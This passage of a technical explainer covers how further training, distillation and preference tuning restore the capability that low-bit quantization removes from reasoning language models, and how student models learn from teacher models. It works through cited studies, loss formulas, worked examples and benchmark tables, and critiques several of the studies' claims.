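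They then used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers on MATH-500, after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They call a failure overthinking when the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The original model made 72 errors, 19 of them from overthinking. The 3-bit AWQ copy made 265, 139 of them from overthinking, so overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 additional errors, or 62%. For the GPTQ copy, it accounts for 29% of the additional errors. The AWQ copy's other errors also more than doubled, from 53 to 126, which means that it had become worse at mathematics as well as more prone to overthinking.

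An intervention by Lotfi and colleagues strengthens the causal claim. Without any training, they lowered the probability of 50 hesitation words at every step. The AWQ copy's score on MATH-500 rose from 47.0 to 61.2, and overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58. Lowering the probability of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Lian and colleagues always picked the likeliest token, which can itself lead to long answers. Lotfi and colleagues used temperature sampling, which adds some randomness to each choice of token, so the long answers in their tests are not just an artefact of that method.

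The penalty recovered about a third of the AWQ copy's loss, raising its average over five tests from 29.0 to 35.2, against 48.5 for the original. But it also raised the original to 50.7, so when both models use it, the gap shrinks by only about a fifth, from 19.5 points to 15.5. Lotfi and colleagues also chose the best penalty strength for each copy after seeing the scores, which favours the method. Bao and colleagues fitted a separate penalty to each word and likewise recovered about a third of the loss in their own AWQ copy of this model, while halving the length of its answers.

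## Can further training restore what low-bit compression removes?

Further training usually recovers more of the capability a model loses to quantization than penalizing hesitation words does, but how much it recovers depends on how badly rounding damaged the model. In NVIDIA's tests of 4-bit copies, further training recovered most of the loss on hard mathematics. In three small reasoning models, it recovered between half and two thirds of the average loss at 3 bits. At 2 bits, it restored much of the mathematical ability of the two larger models, but no coding ability in any of the three.

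### Training with simulated rounding

A quantized model is hard to train directly because training makes many tiny changes to the weights, and a coarse grid can't store them. In the earlier 3-bit example, neighbouring grid points were 0.14 apart, so rounding would erase a change of 0.004.

Quantization-aware training avoids this by keeping a high-precision version of every weight until training ends. Each training step has four parts:

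1. The software rounds the high-precision weights *W* to the grid, which gives the quantized weights *Ŵ*.
2. The model processes some text using *Ŵ*, so the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) includes the effect of rounding.
3. The software calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss.
4. It uses the gradient to adjust *W*, not *Ŵ*.

When training ends, the software rounds *W* one last time and saves only the result, so the file is as small as that of a copy quantized without further training.

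The third part needs a trick. Rounding turns a smooth range of weights into a staircase, and a tiny change in *W* nearly always leaves *Ŵ* where it was. The true gradient for *W* is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training would stand still. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, calculates the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing:

gradient for *W* = gradient for *Ŵ* if *W* lies within the range of the grid, and 0 otherwise

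This is an approximation, but it lets small changes add up. In the 3-bit example, a weight of 0.20 rounds to 0.14. If three training steps each raise the weight by 0.004, it reaches 0.212. That is past 0.21, the midpoint between the grid points 0.14 and 0.28, so the weight now rounds to 0.28.

### Learning from text or from the original

The loss can compare the copy's predictions with either of two things. The ordinary loss uses the next token in the training text, and falls as the copy gives that token a higher probability. The alternative is to make the copy match the probabilities that the original model gives to every possible next token. If *p* is the original's probability for token *y* and *q* is the copy's, this loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

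loss = Σ *p*(*y*) × log(*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the original gives "so" a probability of 60% and "but" 40%, and the training text continues with "so". The ordinary loss pushes the copy towards 100% for "so", while the KL loss pushes it towards the original's 60% and 40%. Training with the KL loss is a form of distillation, with the original as teacher and its quantized copy as student.

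*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compares ordinary training with training to match the original model, using 4-bit copies of a 49-billion-parameter model. After about 0.3 billion tokens of ordinary training, the copy had a loss of 0.408 on new text, the same as the original. However, its KL divergence from the original was 0.311, compared with 0.004 for the copy trained to match the original. Ordinary training had produced a model with the same average loss but noticeably different predictions.

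The difference also shows up in test scores. This table gives results on AIME 2025, averaged over 48 answers to each problem:

| Model | Parameters | Original | NVFP4, no training | NVFP4, ordinary loss | NVFP4, matching the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 | 49 billion | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 | 9 billion | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 | 7 billion | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

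Ordinary training made the two smaller models worse than no training did. The damage was greatest in AceReason, which had learned much of its mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning. Developers usually train such a model on example answers first and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Training the quantized copy on example answers again pulls it back towards the earlier, weaker stage. Training the copy to match the original's probabilities avoids this, because those probabilities reflect what the original learned through reinforcement learning.

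Ordinary training isn't always harmful. Xin and colleagues found that the two losses worked about equally well on a vision-language model that had gone through only one stage of fine-tuning, though rounding had done very little damage to that model.

When the copy learns from the original's probabilities, the choice of training text can matter little. AceReason's copy recovered its math ability just as well from code alone (62.0 on AIME 2025) as from math alone (61.7), but training on random tokens left its scores close to those of a copy with no further training. Using a larger model as the teacher didn't help. The copy of the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 69.8 when it learned from a 12-billion-parameter relative and 71.5 when it learned from its own original.

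These results probably overstate the trained copies' performance slightly. For each run, Xin and colleagues tested ten saved versions and reported the one with the best average on the same benchmarks. This selection could explain a difference of about a point, but not the 13 points that the largest model regained. That model recovered less fully on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where its score rose from 62.1 to 64.5, compared with 66.5 for the original.

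### Results at 3 and 2 bits

In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more severe compression in three reasoning models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They rounded only the weights, with one scale for every 128 weights, and left the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers at full precision. Their full procedure starts from a GPTQ copy, trains it to match the original, and finishes with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. All the training problems were mathematical.

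The results for the largest of the three, Qwen3-4B, were:

| Test | Original | 3 bits, GPTQ only | 3 bits, trained | 2 bits, GPTQ only | 2 bits, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (120 problems) | 58.9 | 34.2 | 41.1 | 0 | 22.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 4.8 | 78.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 5.3 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1 | 38.1 | 45.8 | 20.7 | 25.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.4 | 20.8 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
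| Average | 70.6 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 6.2 | 41.9 |

The gap-closed measure introduced for distilled students also applies here, with the quantized copy before further training as the student and the original model as the teacher. At 3 bits, training closed 47% of the gap for Qwen3-4B, 49% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and 67% for Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, gained the most because GPTQ had lowered its average score the most, from 41.1 to 12.6. Training raised it to 31.7, only 77% of the original's score, while the other two models reached 88–89% of theirs.

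At 2 bits, training closed 37% of the gap in average score for the smallest model and 52–55% for the others, but results differed sharply between subjects. The trained 2-bit copy of Qwen3-4B solved more than three quarters of the problems in MATH-500. However, all three trained models scored zero on LiveCodeBench and did no better than guessing (about 25%) on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. For the smallest model, about a third of the gain in average score came from rising to the guessing level on GPQA-Diamond, where the untrained copy had scored below 1%.

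Lv and colleagues acknowledge that training on mathematics may explain the weak results in other subjects. At 3 bits, though, the same training closed 63% of Qwen3-4B's gap in coding and only 28% of its gap on AIME, a mathematics benchmark. Xin and colleagues likewise found that training on one subject restored another at 4 bits. A plausible explanation is that a 3- or 4-bit copy still has most of its coding ability, so training on any text helps if it makes the copy behave more like the original. At 2 bits, rounding may have damaged that ability so badly that the model has to relearn it from code. The experiment can't show whether 2-bit weights could support coding at all, because no 2-bit copy was trained on code.

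Lv and colleagues also compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B after plain rounding to 3 bits. Ordinary training on example answers brought its average on the three mathematics tests to 61.5, while training it to match the original model brought the average to 73.6. The original scored 82.9. The two methods differed by only 2.5 points for the R1-Distill model, which had originally learned from example answers. This agrees with NVIDIA's finding that ordinary training does the most harm to models that have gone through reinforcement learning.

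Reinforcement learning alone can't repair a badly damaged copy. When Lv and colleagues applied it directly to a 3-bit copy of the R1-Distill model made by simple rounding, the average mathematics score rose only from 10.4 to 10.8. The copy so rarely produced a correct answer that there was almost nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 56.5 to 58.5 in a copy that had been quantized with GPTQ and then trained to match the original.

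Some of that last gain could be new skill that makes up for lost skill elsewhere, rather than restored skill. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could also have improved the 16-bit original, but Lv and colleagues compare the trained copy only with the original as released.

### A repair with 545 examples

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, claim to restore lost capability with much less compute. They quantized three Llama 3 models to 4-bit weights with AWQ and GPTQ, and report that mathematics scores fell by up to 32%. They then trained the two smaller models on 545 examples for two to four minutes on four GPUs, and describe the resulting performance as close to that of the full-precision models.

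The 32% is a relative loss. It comes from the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, whose MATH-500 score fell from 21.0 to 14.2. This 6.8-point drop is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Li and colleagues first trained every model to write its solutions in numbered steps. They then found problems that the original solved and the copy got wrong, and paired the two solutions to make 545 training examples. They trained the copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the correct solution more likely relative to the incorrect one. The training adjusted small added matrices that run alongside the 4-bit weights and amount to less than 1% of the model's parameters. Unlike quantization-aware training, it left the 4-bit weights unchanged.

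The 1-billion-parameter model's AWQ copy rose to a score of 18.2 and its GPTQ copy to 18.8, which closes about 60% of the gap. The 3-billion-parameter model's GPTQ copy rose from 31.6 to 38.2. That would be a full recovery if the original scored 37.4, as one of the study's tables lists, but only a partial one if it scored 40.2, as another lists.

In a later version of the study, Li and colleagues tested seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 332 training examples. They cut off each quantized copy's solutions at the first mistake and had much larger models complete them correctly. The results varied widely. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's AWQ copy rose from 29.0 to 38.4 on MATH-500, almost level with the original's 39.0. The training hardly helped the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which quantization had damaged most. Its AWQ copy rose from 8.2 to 9.4 and its GPTQ copy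 fell from 8.6 to 8.4, against 16.6 for the original.

The later version also gives several reasons to doubt that these examples restored what rounding had removed:

- **General practice.** Random mathematics problems, chosen without regard to the copy's mistakes, produced about 60% of the average gain over three tests and about 40% of the gain on MATH-500. A copy can improve this way without regaining anything specific that it lost.
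- **The original recipe.** Training on complete correct solutions, much as in the 545-example version, gave an average of 51.8 over the three tests. The untrained copies averaged 53.3.
- **Help from larger models.** Because larger models wrote the corrections, the copies may have learned things that their originals never knew.
- **A weakened reference.** The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.5 on the full MATH test before the format training. Afterwards it scored 41.6 on MATH-500, a random sample from the same test. AWQ alone had cost it less than 3 points. Unless the two tests also differed in some other way, learning to write numbered steps did far more harm than quantization, and the repaired copies only had to match this weakened original.

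Neither version reports how the 16-bit original scores after training on the same examples. Without that comparison, a score equal to the original's doesn't show that the copy has recovered what compression removed. The results show only that a few minutes of training can raise a 4-bit copy's score on a particular test.

### Models released in 4 bits

A developer can also train a model for low precision before releasing it. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company used quantization-aware training during post-training, the stage after learning from general text, and stored the model's experts as 4-bit integers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, puts the file at about 594 GB, compared with just over 1 TB for the 8-bit Kimi K2 Instruct, which has the same design. The model has a trillion parameters, so 594 GB is about 4.75 bits per parameter.

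Moonshot reports all of the model's benchmark scores at 4 bits. As with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the 4-bit version is therefore the original, and there is no published 16-bit version to compare it with.

Moonshot probably had higher-precision weights at some point. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*, an article from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, says that Moonshot kept full-precision weights during this training, as the method normally requires. But those weights wouldn't necessarily make a better model, because training adjusted them to work well after rounding and didn't measure how well they worked without it.

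This also makes it hard to check Moonshot AI's claim that the model's savings in time and memory are "lossless". A proper test would need a second model that went through the same training without simulated rounding. The loss from rounding could be close to zero, but scores from the 4-bit model alone can't show that.

According to the specification reproduced in *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, Moonshot extended the method to activations in Kimi K3, using the 8-bit format MXFP8. NVIDIA can report a recovery figure and Moonshot can't, because NVIDIA finished the 16-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Super before training the NVFP4 copy.

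### Files that need repair before use

All the trained copies above had to stay quantized so that they could run in low precision. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed models with codebooks, much as AQLM does, then expanded the compressed file into full-size weights and fine-tuned those without rounding them again. The compressed file saves space only in storage or transfer, because the repaired model needs as much memory as the original.

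The smaller of the two Qwen2 models tested was fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens and the larger on 50 million. The last column shows MMLU recovery corrected for guessing.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU | Loss on web text | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 | – |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 | 97% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 | 95% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 | 74% |
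| | random weights | 25.6 | 6.07 | about 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2.55 | – |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 | 89% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 | 80% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 | 52% |
| | random weights | 27.4 | 6.0 | about 5% |

At 1.15 bits, the small model's MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points, whereas AQLM at the same size scored no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues also gave a model with random weights the same fine-tuning, and it stayed close to the guessing level (the random-weights row). The fine-tuning used a billion tokens, only about 0.01% of what Qwen2 originally trained on, which is far too little to teach a model the contents of MMLU from scratch. The knowledge behind the score of 54.9 must therefore have come mostly from the compressed file.

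The control doesn't show how much the fine-tuning added to a model that already worked. To measure that, Brown and colleagues would have needed to fine-tune the uncompressed model on the same billion tokens. If that had raised its score, the true loss from compression would be larger than 1.6 points.

Going from 16 bits to 1.15 compresses the model about 14-fold, and the 1.6-point drop in downstream performance is nearly three times its standard error. Brown and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as 16-fold compression with no reduction in downstream performance. The model also became much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which raises its perplexity by half, from about 27 to 40. Brown and colleagues didn't test long reasoning or coding, where capability tends to drop more than on MMLU, so 95% is probably an upper estimate of how much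 capability the model kept.

The larger model did much worse. Compression to 1.5 bits cut Qwen2-7B's score from 70.5 to 48.5, leaving only about half of its performance above guessing. The uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 56.5. Compressing that smaller model to 2.03 bits would give a higher score than the 1.5-bit 7B model and a smaller file (about 0.4 GB instead of 1.3 GB). At 3 bits, the method had no advantage over AQLM, which scored 65.6 on MMLU and had a slightly lower loss on web text.

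The results don't establish whether large models are harder or easier to repair. The 7-billion-parameter model received a twentieth of the fine-tuning, or roughly a ninetieth per parameter, and more might have helped considerably. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that models in general may be 10 to 100 times more compressible than standard practice implies. Their most extreme example is Llama-3-70B compressed by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per parameter.

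For that example they measured only the mean squared error between the original and compressed weights, and they didn't run full evaluations on any Llama 3 model. The AWQ experiments showed that a weight's error matters in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the average error over all weights is a poor guide to capability. The average is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights are. If a model's weights are all close to zero, replacing them all with zero makes the model useless even though the error is small.

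Information theory gives another reason for caution. If weights are independent and follow a bell curve, no method that uses *R* bits per weight can reduce the mean squared error below this share of the weights' own mean square:

smallest possible error share = 4^(−*R*)

At 4 bits the limit is 0.4%, at 1.15 bits it is 20%, and at 0.1 bits it is 87%. Real weights aren't fully independent, so a good method can do somewhat better. But a 0.1-bit file could preserve nearly all of Llama-3-70B only if most of the model's weights were predictable from the others. More likely, the error is small because the weights are small. Brown and colleagues did measure loss after retraining in a very small model, Pythia-70M. The loss started to rise steeply below about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per parameter, a compression factor of around 30.

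## How does a student model learn from a teacher, and what limits it?

A student can learn from its teacher's probabilities, from text the teacher writes, or from the teacher's scores for the student's own attempts. Training on text requires only the teacher's outputs, while the other two methods usually require access to its weights. The student's capability depends on its size, what it had learned before distillation, the number and variety of examples, and the compute spent. Researchers disagree about whether a very strong teacher hinders a small student.

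### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The form that takes most from the teacher uses the same Kullback–Leibler loss with which NVIDIA repaired its 4-bit copies. The general version adds a temperature *τ*, which can flatten both models' next-token probabilities before the comparison. A model computes a score, or logit, *z* for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature *τ*, the probability of token *y* is

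*p*_*τ*(*y*) = e^(*z*(*y*) ÷ *τ*) ÷ Σ e^(*z*(*v*) ÷ *τ*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. With *p* for the teacher and *q* for the student,

loss = *τ*² × Σ *p*_*τ*(*y*) × log(*p*_*τ*(*y*) ÷ *q*_*τ*(*y*))

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Without the factor *τ*², a high temperature would also shrink the updates.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can follow.

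| Next token | Teacher | Student | Teacher, *τ* = 2 | Student, *τ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 50% | 69% | 42% |
| Sydney | 8% | 30% | 21% | 32% |
| located | 2% | 20% | 10% | 26% |

At a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.90 × log(0.90 ÷ 0.50) + 0.08 × log(0.08 ÷ 0.30) + 0.02 × log(0.02 ÷ 0.20) = 0.38. The training signal for each logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so training raises the logit for "Canberra" (+0.40) and lowers those for "Sydney" (−0.22) and "located" (−0.18). At a temperature of 2, the signals are +0.55, −0.23 and −0.32, so the least likely token has more influence on training.

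The teacher gives "Canberra" the highest probability, but it also gives "Sydney" four times the probability of "located". Some researchers think such ratios between wrong answers explain why distillation works, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no consensus. In that paper's experiments, a temperature of 1 produced the best students.

This form of distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute these probabilities, but others need the developer to supply them. Developers of proprietary models often don't, according to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026). Models from different families also tend to split text into different tokens, so their probabilities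 don't correspond.

### Training on the teacher's answers and reasoning

Training the student on the teacher's written answers avoids both problems. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers with the ordinary next-token loss. However, each position supplies only one token instead of a full set of probabilities. In the example, the student would need many answers to the same prompt to learn that the teacher gives "Sydney" a probability of 8%.

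Training on reasoning traces uses the same loss on longer text. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem, the developer discards examples with wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest. This filter requires problems with known answers, and it keeps examples where faulty reasoning led to a correct answer. The method also needs only the teacher's outputs, but those outputs must include the reasoning trace. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies typically hide their models' full reasoning from users.

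The quality of the teacher's text can matter a great deal even when the teacher knows little that the student doesn't. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on its own correct answers, which raised its MATH-500 score only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training the original model instead on correct answers from a version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%.

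### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student that learns from finished text practises on sentences it didn't write. When it later writes its own, an early mistake can lead it into a situation that its training never covered, and further mistakes follow. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, address this by training on the student's own output:

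1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes its own next-token probabilities at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The students had 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. The students' average improvement was 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as with older forms of distillation, depending on whether the task was translation, arithmetic or summarization.

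Many on-policy methods reverse the roles of *p* and *q* in the loss. The usual direction penalizes a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher finds likely, so a small student spreads its probability widely, sometimes over poor tokens. The reverse direction penalizes tokens that the student favours and the teacher doesn't. It tends to give better but less varied text. A cheap version looks only at the token the student actually wrote:

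score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student in the example writes "Sydney", the score is log(0.08 ÷ 0.30) = −1.32, and training makes that token less likely. "Canberra" scores +0.59 and becomes more likely.

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. A service that returns only finished answers can't provide them.

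| Form | Who writes the training text | What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | A probability for every possible next token | Weights, or probabilities from the developer |
| Written answers | The teacher | Text | Outputs |
| Reasoning traces | The teacher | Text that includes its reasoning | Outputs that show the reasoning |
| On-policy | The student | Probabilities for the student's text | Weights, or probabilities from the developer |

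The method works badly when student and teacher start far apart. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, show that one update changes the probability *p* of the token the student wrote by roughly

learning rate × |score| × *p* × (1 − *p*)²

or up to twice that. Suppose the teacher gives a token 90%. A student that gives it 0.1% will write it only once in a thousand attempts. Even then, the update raises its probability by only about a tenth as much as it would for a student that started at 50%.

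One experiment trained two students of similar size on the same teacher, a version of the smallest R1-Distill model with extra reinforcement learning. The original R1-Distill model already gave high probability to the tokens the teacher favored, and it learned well. A Qwen3 base model gave those tokens much lower probability, and training moved it further from the teacher at some positions. In one batch, the largest disturbance came from the token that ends an answer, which the student used where the teacher gave it very low probability. Training suppressed that token without teaching the student what to write instead. With continued training, the student's answers became long and repetitive, although the student and teacher still agreed closely on the next token.

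Zhang and colleagues found that training on example answers first gives the student a better start. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training six smaller models in the same order, first on text from larger models and then through on-policy distillation with a teacher of 32 or 235 billion parameters.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for its own variant, which raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10 to above 41 on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 35 after 240. That comparison leaves out the teacher's own training, which included 105 steps of reinforcement learning. On a set of logic puzzles,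 plain on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training, and the student later recovered but stayed below its teacher.

### Size, data and compute

Busbridge and colleagues measured how far the student's size and training text limit it. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, used some as teachers for others, and fitted this formula for the student's loss on new text:

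*L*_S = *L*_T + *L*_T^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*L*_T ÷ (*d*₁ × *L̃*))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁) × (*A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*)^*γ*

Here *L*_T is the teacher's loss, *N* is the student's number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens the student is trained on. *L̃* is the loss the student would have reached on the same amount of text without a teacher. The remaining symbols are fitted positive constants.

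The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, which brings its loss closer to the teacher's. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the growing difficulty of imitation outweighs the gain and the student gets worse. This is the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues locate this point by comparing how well the teacher and student learn, which depends only partly on their size.

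The formula predicts losses to within about 1%. As printed, it always predicts that a student will do worse than its teacher, although some students in the experiments did better.

One finding is that the teacher's size and training text affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for longer is as good as a large one with the same loss, and takes less compute to run. Another is that distillation doesn't improve the best performance a network of a given size can reach, since ordinary training does at least as well with enough text or compute. Distillation is more efficient up to a threshold of text or compute that rises with the student's size, provided that the teacher already exists or has other uses. If the teacher still needs training and would be used for only one student, ordinary training is the better choice.

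The compute bill shows why an existing teacher matters so much. Let *F* be the number of operations a model needs to process one token, roughly twice its number of parameters, and *D*_T the number of tokens in the teacher's training:

compute ≈ 3 × *F*(student) × *D* + *F*(teacher) × *D* + 3 × *F*(teacher) × *D*_T

Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 0.6 × 10²¹ operations. If its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, training the teacher takes 12 × 10²¹ operations, and computing its probabilities for the student's tokens takes another 2 × 10²¹. Someone who already has those probabilities saved only needs to train the student, which takes about 4% of the total operations.

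These results describe students trained from scratch on English web text, and they predict loss, not test scores. The law can't be used to predict how many examples are enough for a student that starts from a pretrained network, as the R1-Distill models did before training on about 800,000 of R1's responses. The Frontier Model Forum says only that the result depends partly on the number of outputs and the available compute. The result also depends on what the student learned in pretraining, which is central to the dispute over strong teachers.

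### Is a stronger teacher worse for a small student?

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on teacher models' solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. One comparison was between two teachers with 32 billion parameters each, one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly. The other was between a teacher with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The table shows the difference in each student's average score on five mathematics tests. A negative number means that the student scored higher after training on the shorter reasoning or on the smaller teacher's solutions.

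| Student | Parameters | Long minus short reasoning | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | −0.6 | +1.6 |
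| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | +3.8 | +4.3 |

The trend across sizes is clearer than any single difference. AIME counts for a fifth of the average and has only 30 problems, so two AIME problems account for 1.3 points of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's 3.1-point difference. The evidence against long reasoning is also stronger than the evidence against large teachers, which produced worse results for only three students.

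Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students know too little about the subject to follow a strong teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter student specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long reasoning than a general one of the same size. They recommend training on a mix of one part long reasoning to four parts short. With this mix, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 with short reasoning alone.

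Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, call the problem the "Gap Curse" and change the teacher instead. They use reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for correct solutions that are concise and close to what the student might write. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher averaged 67.9 on four reasoning tests, and their 0.5-billion-parameter student averaged 33.1. Ordinary distillation raised the student's average to 39.2, closing 18% of the gap with the teacher. Distillation from the adapted teacher raised it to 45.5, closing 36% of the gap.

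Training the teacher only to match its student's probabilities eventually made both models worse. In Lei and colleagues' experiment with a Qwen teacher, the student's score on questions about dates first rose from 30.2% to 38.5%. The teacher's score then fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and the student's dropped to 29.0%.

These results show that a teacher can be made easier to learn from, but not that a stronger teacher is worse, because the main comparison uses only one original teacher for each student. The second pair of models adds little evidence because its student, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, scored close to or below chance after distillation from the adapted teacher: 25.7% on a test with four options, 22.1% on one with five and 42.8% on yes-or-no questions.

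Kajitsuka and colleagues make the more basic objection that Li, Yue and colleagues never compared the students with their own scores before distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiments with the published code and data, most of the Qwen students became worse at mathematics after distillation, so the comparison between teachers mostly showed which one did less damage. They also report that a remedy from earlier work, presumably mixing long and short reasoning, had looked effective largely because it updated the student's weights fewer times.

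The original data also disadvantaged strong teachers because Li, Yue and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved. This choice isolates the effect of the explanations but removes the problems that only the stronger teacher can solve. Kajitsuka and colleagues restored those problems and chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers outscored the students by at least 30 points. Distillation now helped on most tasks.

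The capacity gap persisted in a later study, which looked for tasks where the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost that advantage as students grew. In the comparison of teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked showed this pattern. Only 2 of 10 showed it in the comparison of short and long reasoning, whereas the earlier study had found long reasoning to be the greater handicap. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points and the counts could easily change.

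On the two tasks where the teachers differed most, the stronger teacher's students did as well as the weaker teacher's or better. The stronger teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples, and its advantage largely disappeared when the students were trained on equal numbers of them. Stronger teachers thus helped mainly by solving more problems, and students did not learn noticeably better from their explanations.

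The capacity gap is probably real, but it depends more on how well the teacher and student match than on the teacher's strength. The scaling law, the mathematics specialist and the on-policy experiments all support this. A developer who can collect many correct examples has little reason to avoid a much stronger teacher, and can first train a poorly matched student on simpler text.

### New knowledge and pass@k

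Distillation can make a student more reliable on problems it sometimes solves already, or let it solve problems that were out of reach. Kim and colleagues separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves question *i* with probability *p*_*i* on each attempt, then over *N* questions

pass@k = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*_*i*)^*k*]

With *k* = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. In their example, one model solves two questions 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while another solves all three half the time. The first model is more accurate (60% against 50%), but the second has a higher pass@256 (100% against 85%). A high pass@k is most useful when software can check the attempts, such as by running tests on code.

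Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2%, but its pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%. To find out whether distillation does more, Kim and colleagues compared that original model with two students built on it:

- **R1-Distill**, whose training responses probably covered much that the original didn't know.
- **A "reasoning-only" student**, which they trained on up to four correct solutions to each problem that the original had solved at least once in 256 attempts. The teacher was Qwen's QwQ-32B.

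The reasoning-only student's accuracy on MATH-500 was 68%, against 60% for the original model, but its lead shrank and then disappeared as the number of attempts grew. R1-Distill stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts. On AIME 2025, it reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, while the original reached 56.7% and did not improve with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge, and that new patterns of reasoning improve only accuracy.

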